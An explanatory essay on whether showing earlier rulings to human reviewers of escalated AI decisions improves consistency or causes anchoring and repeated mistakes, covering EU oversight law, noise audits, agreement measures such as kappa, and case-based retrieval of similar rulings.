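# Showing Earlier Rulings to Human Reviewers of Escalated AI Decisions: Consistency, Anchoring and Repeated Mistakes

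## How AI decisions reach a human reviewer, and what earlier rulings might change

Organisations use AI systems to remove posts, screen job applicants, assess benefit claims and carry out tasks on a computer. Most of these organisations send some decisions to a person because the system's confidence was low, the stakes are high, a rule requires it or someone has appealed. These are escalated decisions, and the person who decides them is the reviewer. A ruling is the reviewer's recorded decision, with any reasons given.

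An organisation that handles many escalated decisions soon builds up a large store of rulings. Precedent retrieval means searching that store when a new case arrives and showing the reviewer the rulings on similar cases. A ruling becomes a precedent when a reviewer uses it as a ground for deciding a later case. Courts in many countries have worked this way for centuries, but the effects are much less clear for a moderator with a long queue or an official checking a benefit refusal. Reviewers may agree with one another more and may judge better, but they may also just repeat whatever the first reviewer decided.

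### One appeal from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman posts a photograph of an injured man lying in a street, with a caption about a bombing. The platform's moderation system scores the image for graphic violence and removes the post within seconds because the score is above the removal threshold. She gets a notice that names the rule and offers an appeal. She appeals, saying that she took the picture herself and that it is news.

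A reviewer opens the file and finds the post, the rule, the system's score and her two sentences. A panel beside them shows five earlier rulings, which a search program picked because the posts' images and captions resemble hers. Reviewers upheld the removal in four of these cases. In the fifth, a reviewer restored the post and noted that the caption reported a public event.

The reviewer's options depend on whether those rulings are binding or advisory. The reviewer must follow a binding precedent once they find that it applies, but may set aside an advisory one. In either case, the reviewer can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters, for example if the four removed posts mocked the victims and this one does not. Someone with enough authority can also overrule an earlier ruling, declaring it wrong so that it no longer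 guides later cases. If the reviewer restores the post and adds a line of reasons, that ruling enters the store and may be one of the five shown to a colleague next month.

In the European Union, the platform must then send her a reasoned decision and tell her about out-of-court dispute settlement, under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Platforms therefore already have to produce much of the material for a store of precedents. Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* reports that one dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned over three quarters of the platform decisions in the 1,500 disputes it ruled on. This is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which disputes to bring and the Centre overturned decisions on more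 than one ground. But it suggests that a store of a platform's own decisions could include many that an outsider would reverse.

### Other routes to a person

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output and send anything below a threshold to a reviewer. The number of outputs sent can depend heavily on technical settings. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight plausible set-ups, varying in such things as the prompt and the output format. A hypothetical rule flagged every output scoring below 0.99. Accuracy hardly changed between set-ups (68.2% to 70.3%), but the share of flagged outputs ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Some of that spread may reflect how Yorke extracted the score, because when the model reasoned before answering, the program could read the probability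 at a point before the final answer. Technical settings can still determine which cases reach a person, and therefore which rulings later reviewers can find.

High stakes are a separate reason to involve a person, however confident the system is. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment software in which AI components read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final choice. Staff may never see applicants whom the software ranks too low for the shortlist.

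People may also have a legal right to human review, for example when they contest an automated refusal of credit. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may ask permission before they delete files or spend money. The reviewer is then often the user, who decides in seconds with a click and records no reasons, so the decision offers little guidance for later cases.

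Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They count escalating a decision as one such intervention, along with correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the system. They add that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. Earlier rulings could give reviewers some of that understanding, but not the power to change a decision.

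The way cases reach reviewers also affects which rulings are stored. Appeals bring in decisions that somebody contested, while a confidence threshold brings in cases where the system had low confidence. If all the stored rulings come from appeals, they won't cover mistakes that nobody noticed, and they may not apply well to cases that reach a reviewer another way.

### What EU law requires of human review

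The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview says include software for sorting CVs, credit scoring and some systems that govern access to essential public services. The text on the Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

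For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If both people first look at the same earlier rulings, their agreement is weaker evidence that the match is correct than if each had judged alone.

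Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article mentions rulings by earlier reviewers, so an organisation can show or withhold them, and the warning about over-reliance covers only what the AI system produces. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises that warning, arguing that the Act concentrates on providers and deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Showing a panel of precedents is a design choice, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still not think of the panel as a source of it.

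None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

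Older law already gives some people a human reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that such decisions are lawful only with express consent, where a contract makes them necessary or where legislation authorises them. Where the basis is consent or contract, the regulation's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. PANELFIT's guidance, *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all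 the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. A reviewer who copied the nearest precedent without reading the file would not meet that standard. The GDPR itself may change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that governments were about to negotiate amendments with the Parliament.

The relevant rule for the removed photograph is Article 20(6) of the DSA, which requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to leave them to automated means alone. It is disputed whether a person must read each complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that supervising the system as a whole is enough. They rely on the rule's wording and on the volume of moderation, since YouTube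 removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They propose that experts study representative samples of decisions, with individual human review kept for the most serious measures, above all the loss of an account. A European Parliament question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, asks the Commission how it enforces the rule. If Griffin and Stallman are right, the woman with the photograph may have no right to a human reviewer, but the few rulings that experts did write would probably make better precedents than thousands of hurried ones.

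### What reviewers stand to gain and lose

The best argument for showing precedents is equal treatment. Two people who post nearly the same picture should get the same outcome, regardless of who reviews it or when. Reviewers who cannot see what their colleagues decided have no direct way to pursue this consistency. Precedents may also save time, because a reviewer who finds a settled answer need not work it out again. Reviewers leave or work in different countries, and without a record of earlier rulings, newcomers have to answer the same hard questions from scratch.

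Much of the worry is that a reviewer who sees "removal upheld" four times before looking closely at the photograph may start from that answer and adjust too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Another worry is entrenchment, in which a mistaken ruling persists because later rulings follow it. The panel in the example shows four rulings against one, but it does not show whether the four reviewers reached their view independently or three of them went along with the first. Four independent judgments are real evidence about the right answer, but if three reviewers went along, the four rulings amount to little more than the first reviewer's opinion. Much of the disagreement about precedent retrieval is over which kind of agreement a store of rulings mostly contains.

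A more mundane problem is that the earlier rulings may be poor matches. A search program that compares images and captions will find other pictures of injured men, but the appeal may need to be decided on the purpose of the post. Rules also change. Griffin and Stallman point out in their Verfassungsblog article that platforms constantly revise their guidelines, so even a conscientious review body would often have to depart from its own earlier decisions. They also doubt that court-style precedent can work on content so varied and plentiful. Their objection seems strongest against binding precedents. An advisory panel that dropped old rulings whenever the rule changed would avoid part of it, though someone would have to keep the stored rulings up to date.

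### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Consistency is not accuracy, which is the closeness of rulings to the right answer. A little arithmetic shows how far apart they can drift. Suppose many reviewers score the severity of the same post from 0 to 100, and the right score is 50. Any one reviewer's error has two parts: the distance from that reviewer's score to the group's mean, and the distance from the group's mean to 50. Square the errors and average them over all the reviewers, and the cross term vanishes, because distances from a mean add up to zero. What remains is

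mean squared error = variance + (systematic error)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures noise, which is the scatter among reviewers' scores. The systematic error is the gap between the reviewers' mean score and the right score. The invented figures below compare reviewers who see no precedents with reviewers who see slightly wrong or badly wrong ones.

| Precedents shown | Mean score | Standard deviation | Systematic error | Mean squared error |
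|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 0 | 400 + 0 = 400 |
| Slightly wrong | 55 | 10 | 5 | 100 + 25 = 125 |
| Badly wrong | 70 | 8 | 20 | 64 + 400 = 464 |

Slightly wrong precedents help here because they remove far more scatter than they add systematic error. Badly wrong ones do harm, even though the reviewers who see them agree with one another most. With a standard deviation of 8, the harm begins once the group's mean is more than about 18 points off. An organisation that tracked only inter-rater reliability, the extent to which reviewers of the same cases independently agree, would rank the worst panel first. Tracking only agreement is tempting because it just requires giving one case to two people, whereas measuring accuracy requires a right answer.

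Similarly, in the classification experiment, all eight of Yorke's set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' on 191 of 1,199 questions. Anyone who treated unanimity as proof would have accepted all 191 labels. However, the set-ups were versions of one model, not separate reviewers, and the human coding is only a reference.

The ranking in the table changes when scores are averaged over many cases. Independent errors in both directions tend to cancel, so the average of 100 unaided scores will typically miss the right value by only about 2 points. The average under slightly wrong precedents stays about 5 points too high regardless of the number of cases, because the precedents push every score in the same direction. With these figures, the unaided reviewers have the more accurate average once there are more than twelve cases. The accuracy of the average matters to anyone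 concerned with totals, such as how much war reporting a platform removes or how much a benefits office underpays. It does not help the woman with the photograph, because she gets only one ruling and bears any error in it.

When the outcome is yes or no, a smaller average error in scores doesn't always mean fewer wrong decisions. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the platform removes anything above 60, so a post that deserves 50 should stay up. Unaided reviewers would wrongly remove it about 31% of the time. Slightly wrong precedents would cut the squared error from 400 to 125 but leave that rate at about 31%, because the scores would vary less but center closer to the threshold. With badly wrong precedents, the rate would rise to about 89%.

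### How few direct tests there are

An experiment could directly test whether real precedents resemble the second row of the table or the third. It would take escalated AI decisions, show earlier rulings to a random subset of reviewers, include some rulings known to be wrong, and measure both agreement and accuracy. Almost no published studies do all of this. Research on human oversight has mostly examined how people respond to the machine's own output. Gaube and colleagues draw on work showing that overseers miss faulty outputs and sometimes add errors of their own. Yorke counted the outputs that a rule would send to review but did not observe any reviewer's decision.

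Most of the usable evidence comes from moderators, jurors, doctors and judges who saw earlier cases in other settings. This evidence is most relevant where the task is also to judge a new case with old ones in view. It applies less well when the reviewer also sees the AI's answer, because that answer can act as an anchor too, and an earlier ruling might strengthen or weaken its effect.

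## How much reviewers disagree when they judge alone

Showing precedents can make reviewers more consistent only if the reviewers disagree without them. An organisation can measure this baseline disagreement by having several people judge the same cases without conferring and comparing their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony explains that the judgments must be independent because people who hear a colleague's view first, especially a boss's, drift towards it. For the same reason, an organisation cannot measure the baseline using reviewers who have already looked at a panel of precedents.

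### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer. It misleads when one outcome is much more common than the other, because two people who almost always keep posts up will agree most of the time whether or not they read them. Cohen's kappa, which applies to two reviewers who sort cases into categories, allows for this:

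κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of blocking but chose which posts to block at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

Suppose two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 posts. If each blocks 50, they would both block 25% of posts and both keep 25% by chance, so p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each blocks only 10, they would both block 1% and both keep 81% by chance, so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

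| Posts each reviewer blocks | Both block | Only one blocks | Both keep | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 10 of 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80% | −0.11 |

The two reviewers who each block 10 of the 100 posts never block the same one. Every blocked post would have stayed up if the other reviewer had judged it, but readers couldn't tell that from a platform's report of "80% agreement".

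Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but starts from disagreement. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the cases. It can handle any number of reviewers, even if some of them skipped cases. On a numerical scale, it can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For the two examples above, alpha is almost the same as kappa.

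For numerical scores, such as a severity rating or the length of a suspension, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + reviewer variance + residual variance)

Some versions leave out the reviewer variance, so the figure does not fall when one reviewer always scores ten points above another. That difference matters to an appellant who gets the harsher reviewer, so the version above, which includes it, is usually the right one for escalated decisions.

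Professionals can score low on these measures. An analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, described in Discover Magazine, found an average kappa of 0.17 among academic referees judging almost 20,000 submissions. If two referees would agree on half the papers by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means they actually agree on about 58%.

### Audits that used identical cases

In the best-known noise audit, underwriters at an insurance company priced identical policies and claims adjusters valued identical claims. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*, the median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among adjusters. Each percentage, or index, is the gap between two people's figures divided by the average of the two. In an example from Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise*, two employees value a case at $600 and $1,000, so the $400 gap divided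 by the $800 average gives an index of 50%. The same article reports average indices of 48% and 60% at two financial firms whose executives had expected 5% to 10%. Sibony says in the McKinsey interview that any two analysts at an investment firm who received the same company accounts differed by 44% on average in their valuations.

Nobody knew the right premium or valuation in these exercises, so the figures measure how much the judgments varied, not how accurate they were. Kahneman and Sibony recall in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that the insurer's executives had no idea they had this problem. In ordinary work each policy goes to one underwriter, so nobody sees what a second one would have charged. Most escalated decisions also go to a single reviewer.

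Research on judges is older and more detailed. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent real case files, with names and other identifying details changed, to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. For one defendant, the sentences ran from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve of the 45 judges who sentenced that defendant gave 15 years or more and twelve gave eight years or less, so the spread was not due to a few outliers. In 16 of the 20 cases chosen to represent the courts' normal work, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison. Parole would have narrowed the differences in time served but not removed them. Depending on the sentence, the first defendant would have become eligible for parole after anywhere from one year to nearly seven.

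Five years later, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, asked federal judges across the country to sentence the offenders in 16 invented cases. Each case gave seven facts, such as the offence, the offender's age and the sum of money involved. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years, according to the Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*. Among the 208 judges whose answers Clancy and colleagues analysed, differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and their figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.46. The cases accounted for only 1% of the variance in supervision and 4% of the variance in fines. The judges might have agreed more if they had seen fuller files, although Clancy and colleagues cite evidence that people who pass sentence or grant parole rarely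 rely on more than about five factors.

None of these professionals saw a proposed answer before judging, whereas the reviewer of an escalated decision usually knows what the AI system decided or proposed. Two reviewers who both lean towards the system's answer will agree more often than two who judge unaided, so these audits may overstate how much reviewers of AI decisions disagree. The audits also concern amounts of money and years in prison, which leave more room to differ than a choice between keeping and removing a post.

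### Comparing caseloads when nobody decides the same case twice

When no two people decide the same case, researchers can compare how often different officials say yes. This works best if the office assigns cases at random, because officials with enough cases then get a similar mix, as TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* explains. The law professor Daniel Ho reports that New York immigration judges who received asylum cases regardless of merit granted between 6% and 91% of them. If the judges at the two ends of that range had decided the same applications, they would have disagreed on at least 85% of them. U.S. disability judges granted between 4% and 98% of claims, though differences in caseload might explain part of that range.

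These rates come from officials' decisions about real people, in cases much like a contested benefit refusal. However, the range describes the most extreme judges, not a typical pair. Grant rates also miss some disagreement, because two judges who each grant half their cases have the same rate even if they would disagree on every case.

### Which kinds of noise precedents could reduce

Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise into three types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one judge consistently sentences bank robbers more harshly than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. For example, one moderator may be strict about injuries and relaxed about insults, while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist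 reads the same mammogram differently on different days. If the three are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

Pattern noise is the largest of the three kinds of noise, according to slides on the National Academies website, and both sentencing studies fit that claim. In Clancy and colleagues' data, the judge's general severity accounted for 21% of the variance in prison terms and interactions for 34%. Most of the interactions were between individual judges and particular case features, above all the type of offence, because judges differed on how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Each judge saw each case only once, so some of the 34% may be occasion noise.

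Partridge and Eldridge reached a similar result by ranking 50 judges from most to least severe in each of 13 cases. Twenty-nine of the judges had an average rank close to the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Retraining the few consistently harsh judges would have done little to reduce the disparity.

Precedents seem likely to reduce level noise when the outcome is an amount. A reviewer who tends to hand out 30-day suspensions will notice if five colleagues gave seven days for similar posts. Precedents also let the reviewer judge whether a post is worse than earlier ones, and Sibony says in the McKinsey interview that such relative judgments tend to be less noisy than ratings on an absolute scale.

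Pattern noise is harder to reduce by showing earlier rulings. In the example of the photograph from a bombing, one reviewer might give great weight to news value and another to the victim's dignity. Four earlier rulings on injured men would not settle that difference unless they involved news reports and the earlier reviewers had recorded how they weighed the two. So well-matched cases and written reasons matter most for reducing pattern noise, which is probably the largest type.

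A reviewer's own past rulings may be the most useful precedents for reducing occasion noise. A reviewer who sees how they ruled on a similar appeal in March can at least explain a different ruling in June. But the store of rulings grows and the search program may change, so the same reviewer could see different precedents for nearly identical cases on different days. Showing precedents would then add a new source of variation to their rulings while removing an old one.

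Putting advice in the file does not necessarily make people agree more. In two further cases, Partridge and Eldridge gave half the judges a sentence recommendation from a fictitious probation officer. Those judges chose the recommended sentence somewhat more often than judges who had not seen it, but the difference could have been due to chance. The statistical test could detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Judges may also give less weight to an anonymous officer's recommendation than to a ruling by a colleague they know.

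### Moderators, users and automated decisions

The largest recent study comes closer to AI review. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of public logs from 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site whose volunteer moderators work alongside automated filters. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove 3.7 million comments. A case counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as about one case in seven. But each disputed case involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the comments were disputed.

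The figure counts reversals in a log rather than independent judgments, so it is not comparable with figures from noise audits. A second moderator could usually see that somebody had already acted, and most comments that only one person checked count as undisputed because nobody else looked. Independent double-checking might well have found more disagreement. The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

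In many disputes, a human was correcting a crude filter. One filter removed a joke about a "europoor" keeping their body fat up until spring because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. Alipour and colleagues found that 87% of the disputed sequences began with an automated action and ended with a human one, while 8% began and ended with human actions. They also report that only 46% of disputed cases involved an automated moderator, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so it is unclear what share of disputes were filter mistakes and what share were real disagreements between humans.

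When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct novices. It could also mean that senior moderators feel freer to overrule people. A store of precedents built from such logs would record the last action as the ruling, whether it came from better judgment or higher rank.

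Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared decisions on the same rude or harmful comments from an American publisher's site: an AI system's choice to publish a comment or hold it for a moderator, the professional moderators' final ruling, and the later opinions of 863 registered users, who judged about ten comments each. The users would have published roughly two-thirds of the comments. Their choices were closer to the AI system's than to the professionals', and the splits were widest over hate speech. The categories may explain part of that pattern, since holding a comment for review is milder than blocking it. The study still shows that how closely an AI system matches human judgment depends on which people it is compared with.

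Neither study measured how much reviewers agree on AI agents' requests. Usually only the user answers such a request, so there is no second judgment to compare. An audit would have to show several people the same recorded requests, along with what the user had asked for and what the agent had done by then.

### Why escalated cases should produce more disagreement

Escalating decisions because the AI's confidence is low or because someone appeals tends to filter out the easy cases. Suppose reviewers would agree on 98% of 900 easy decisions and on 65% of 100 hard ones. They would agree on almost 95% of all 1,000, but on only 65% if they saw just the hard ones, even though they were no worse at the job. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a random sample of decisions will therefore overestimate how often they agree on escalated ones.

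Alipour and colleagues asked language models to predict final moderation decisions on Reddit from the comment and the community's rules. Guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. Llama 70B, an older open model, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases that only humans had handled and about 0.51 on cases where humans had contradicted one another. It scored 0.59 on cases where people had reversed a filter, so those cases were not unusually hard. Escalated decisions probably include both obvious machine errors, on which most reviewers would agree, and cases that are difficult for anyone. Cases that reach a person only because a rule requires it may not be hard at all.

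Kappa can be higher for escalated posts than for routine ones even when percent agreement is lower. If two reviewers each block 2% of routine posts and agree on 97% of them, kappa is about 0.23. If each blocks half of the escalated posts and they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.50. Anyone comparing the routine and escalated queues should report both measures, along with how often reviewers chose each outcome.

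### Disagreements about values

Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability, but it is not always obvious which variability is unwanted. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they hoped to achieve with a sentence. In 12 of the 16 cases, no goal had majority support. For a young man with a long record who led a small fraud, the judges split almost evenly among deterring others, deterring him, reforming him, keeping him off the streets and giving him what he deserved. Their sentences could therefore differ even if none of them had misread the file. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback find the evidence persuasive that differences in sentencing philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity before federal guidelines came in. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge in their study might have a rational and consistent approach that differed from those of the other judges.

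Something similar happens in moderation. In Barnoy's study, users who would have published a comment often agreed that it was unpleasant but said it wasn't bad enough to reject, or they appealed to free speech. Barnoy therefore doesn't assume that anyone who disagreed with the professionals was wrong.

An audit alone cannot distinguish this kind of disagreement from carelessness, but asking reviewers for their reasons helps. The distinction matters when deciding how to use precedents. If a reviewer missed the caption on the photograph, a similar earlier case may remind them to read it. But if two reviewers disagree about whether news value outweighs a victim's dignity, a precedent means that appellants are treated equally, but according to the view of whoever happened to rule first. The people responsible for the rule would do better to decide that question openly.

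### Other ways to reduce disagreement

Writing a clearer rule is the obvious alternative to showing precedents, but the evidence that it works is weaker than one might expect. More than ten years after Congress passed the law that led to the federal sentencing guidelines, Hofer and colleagues found no consensus on whether the guidelines had reduced unwarranted disparity. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) studied a revision of the health code in Seattle and King County that put half of the inspection items on a checklist and left inspectors to recall the rest. They detected no effect of the checklist on inspectors' behavior across about 95,000 inspections.

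Calibration sessions, in which reviewers discuss cases and try to settle on a shared standard, have a mixed record. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit met weekly to discuss pending sentences, and Judge Theodore Levin reported that the meetings affected about a third of the sentences. Judges in Brooklyn held similar councils, and all ten Brooklyn judges in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment had at least two years' experience of them, yet they disagreed widely when they sentenced alone. It seems that discussing a case can change that decision without teaching people to judge later cases alike.

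The strongest evidence for any of these methods comes from a randomized trial with food safety inspectors in the same county. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) randomly assigned half of the inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, each inspector in this group spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored health code violations separately, then discussed their differences. Managers and researchers used the disagreements to decide which parts of the code needed written guidance and training, and the group worked through that guidance and training in weekly meetings.

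In 60% of their joint visits, the paired inspectors cited major items differently, even though they had seen the same conditions and agreed on the risks (Ho and Elias, 2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). A visit counts toward the 60% if the inspectors differed on even one item. If each inspection covered 20 items, they could agree on more than 95% of items overall and still differ in 60% of visits.

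Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in the two groups carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations they recorded by 17% to 19%, mostly because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite restaurants began to do so. This appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors. The evidence is unusual because it covers later decisions that people made alone. The trial had no answer key, so it cannot prove that the extra citations were correct. It also tested joint visits, meetings and new guidance together, and Ho and Elias acknowledge that substantial variation remained.

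Peer review may not work as well outside food inspection. In a three-year randomized experiment, 336 scientists agreed to comment on American patent applications, but the results were weaker and the costs higher than expected (Ho and Ouellette, 2020, *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*). Those scientists were outsiders advising an examiner, whereas the food inspectors compared notes with people who did the same job.

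The inspectors' programme took a fifth of each participant's working week. Once built, a panel of precedents adds perhaps a minute or two to each case, so it could be worth having even if it achieved less than the programme. The fairest comparison would give one group of reviewers the panel and another written guidance drawn from the same disputed cases. If the guidance worked equally well, reviewers could apply the settled answer without first seeing how a colleague had ruled.

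## How similar cases are found, compared and set aside

A panel of earlier rulings helps a reviewer only if it shows the right ones. Researchers in computing and law use the term "case-based reasoning" for deciding new cases from old ones. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Case Repositories* that theologians and lawyers practised it as casuistry between the 14th and 17th centuries, analysing the circumstances of each case instead of strictly applying a general theory.

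### From a request to a stored ruling

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's databases asks permission to delete 4,200 customer records last used before 2019. The agent reports that the customers have agreed, that no backup will remain, and that a legal hold applies. A legal hold is an order to keep documents that may be needed in a lawsuit. The company has three earlier rulings on old records.

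| Case | Customers agreed | Deletion permanent | Legal hold | Ruling | Reviewer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Approved | The customers agreed |
| B | No | Yes | No | Refused | Nobody could undo it |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | The legal hold |
| New request | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |

Case-based reasoning handles the request in six steps. First, a person or a program describes it in terms that allow comparison. This takes judgment, for example on whether a box that customers ticked years ago counts as agreement. A search then retrieves earlier rulings, and the reviewer compares them with the request and adapts an old answer or rejects it. Here they might approve the deletion only for records outside the hold, which no earlier reviewer did. Finally, the reviewer decides and stores the ruling with its facts and reasons. If the entry contains only the agent's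 text and the word "approved", nobody can later tell which facts mattered.

### Comparing cases by factors

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s, a program that built arguments about American trade-secret disputes. It compared cases along 13 dimensions, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. In the 1990s, Ashley and Vincent Aleven built its successor, CATO, to teach law students to argue from precedents. CATO used factors instead of dimensions. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes factors as stereotypical fact patterns that legal experts distilled from accounts of cases. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side. In the deletion example, the records' age and the customers' agreement favour approval, while permanence and a legal hold favour refusal.

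Factors are simpler than dimensions but lose some information. Deleting four million records is riskier than deleting forty, so the number of records is a dimension. To turn it into a factor, somebody must set a threshold for "large", which reviewers can then no longer dispute case by case.

HYPO treated one precedent as closer than another only if it shared with the new case everything the other shared, and something more. Ruling A is therefore closer to the new request than ruling B, because A also shares the customers' agreement. Neither A nor C is closer than the other, because only A shares the permanence and only C shares the hold. HYPO would set out the argument in three moves. One side cites A for approval. The other replies that A involved no legal hold, and cites C for refusal. The first side may then try to distinguish C because the company could have restored those records. That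 fails because losing the records permanently strengthens the argument for refusal. A and C share the same number of facts with the request, so the choice between them depends on which side their differences from it help.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinction, in CATO's terms, as either a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case. Ruling A's only distinction is the hold, and Ruling B's is the customers' agreement. Ruling C has none.

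Some distinctions between cases matter little because another fact serves the same purpose as the missing one. Suppose a reviewer once approved a deletion partly because a backup existed. A new request involves no backup, but every customer has a copy of their own record. Someone arguing for approval can downplay the missing backup, since the copies also make the information recoverable. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if the other side can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it in this way.

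Zhang and colleagues tested language models on 253 pairs of invented trade-secret cases with four factors each. Every model found all the distinctions, but the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, found exactly the right set of significant ones in only 11% to 34% of pairs. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. An organisation may not need a language model for this step, because the researchers used an ordinary program to apply the definitions and produce their answer key. A language model could pick out the factors in each request and leave the comparison to such a program.

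Drawing up the list of factors takes the most work. CATO's builders could use settled trade-secret decisions, but a platform would need a list for each of its rules and would have to revise it whenever the rule changed. The work may be easier for agents' requests, because a company's own systems often record whether a backup or a legal hold exists.

### Comparing cases by text

Searching by text avoids the list. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The search program then typically ranks the stored cases by cosine similarity:

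similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the same program can search appeals about photographs, benefits or databases.

But the facts that decide a case may make up very little of its text. Suppose the request behind ruling A read: "Delete 3,900 customer records last used before 2019. The customers have agreed. No backup will remain. No legal hold applies." It differs from the new request in two words out of twenty. The request behind ruling C read: "Put accounts closed before 2015 in the recycle folder. Every holder ticked the erasure box. Solicitors in the Harmon dispute want the files kept." It shares only the words "before" and "the" with the new request. A text search would very probably put A at the top of the panel,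 and a hurried reviewer would see that what looks like the same job was approved.

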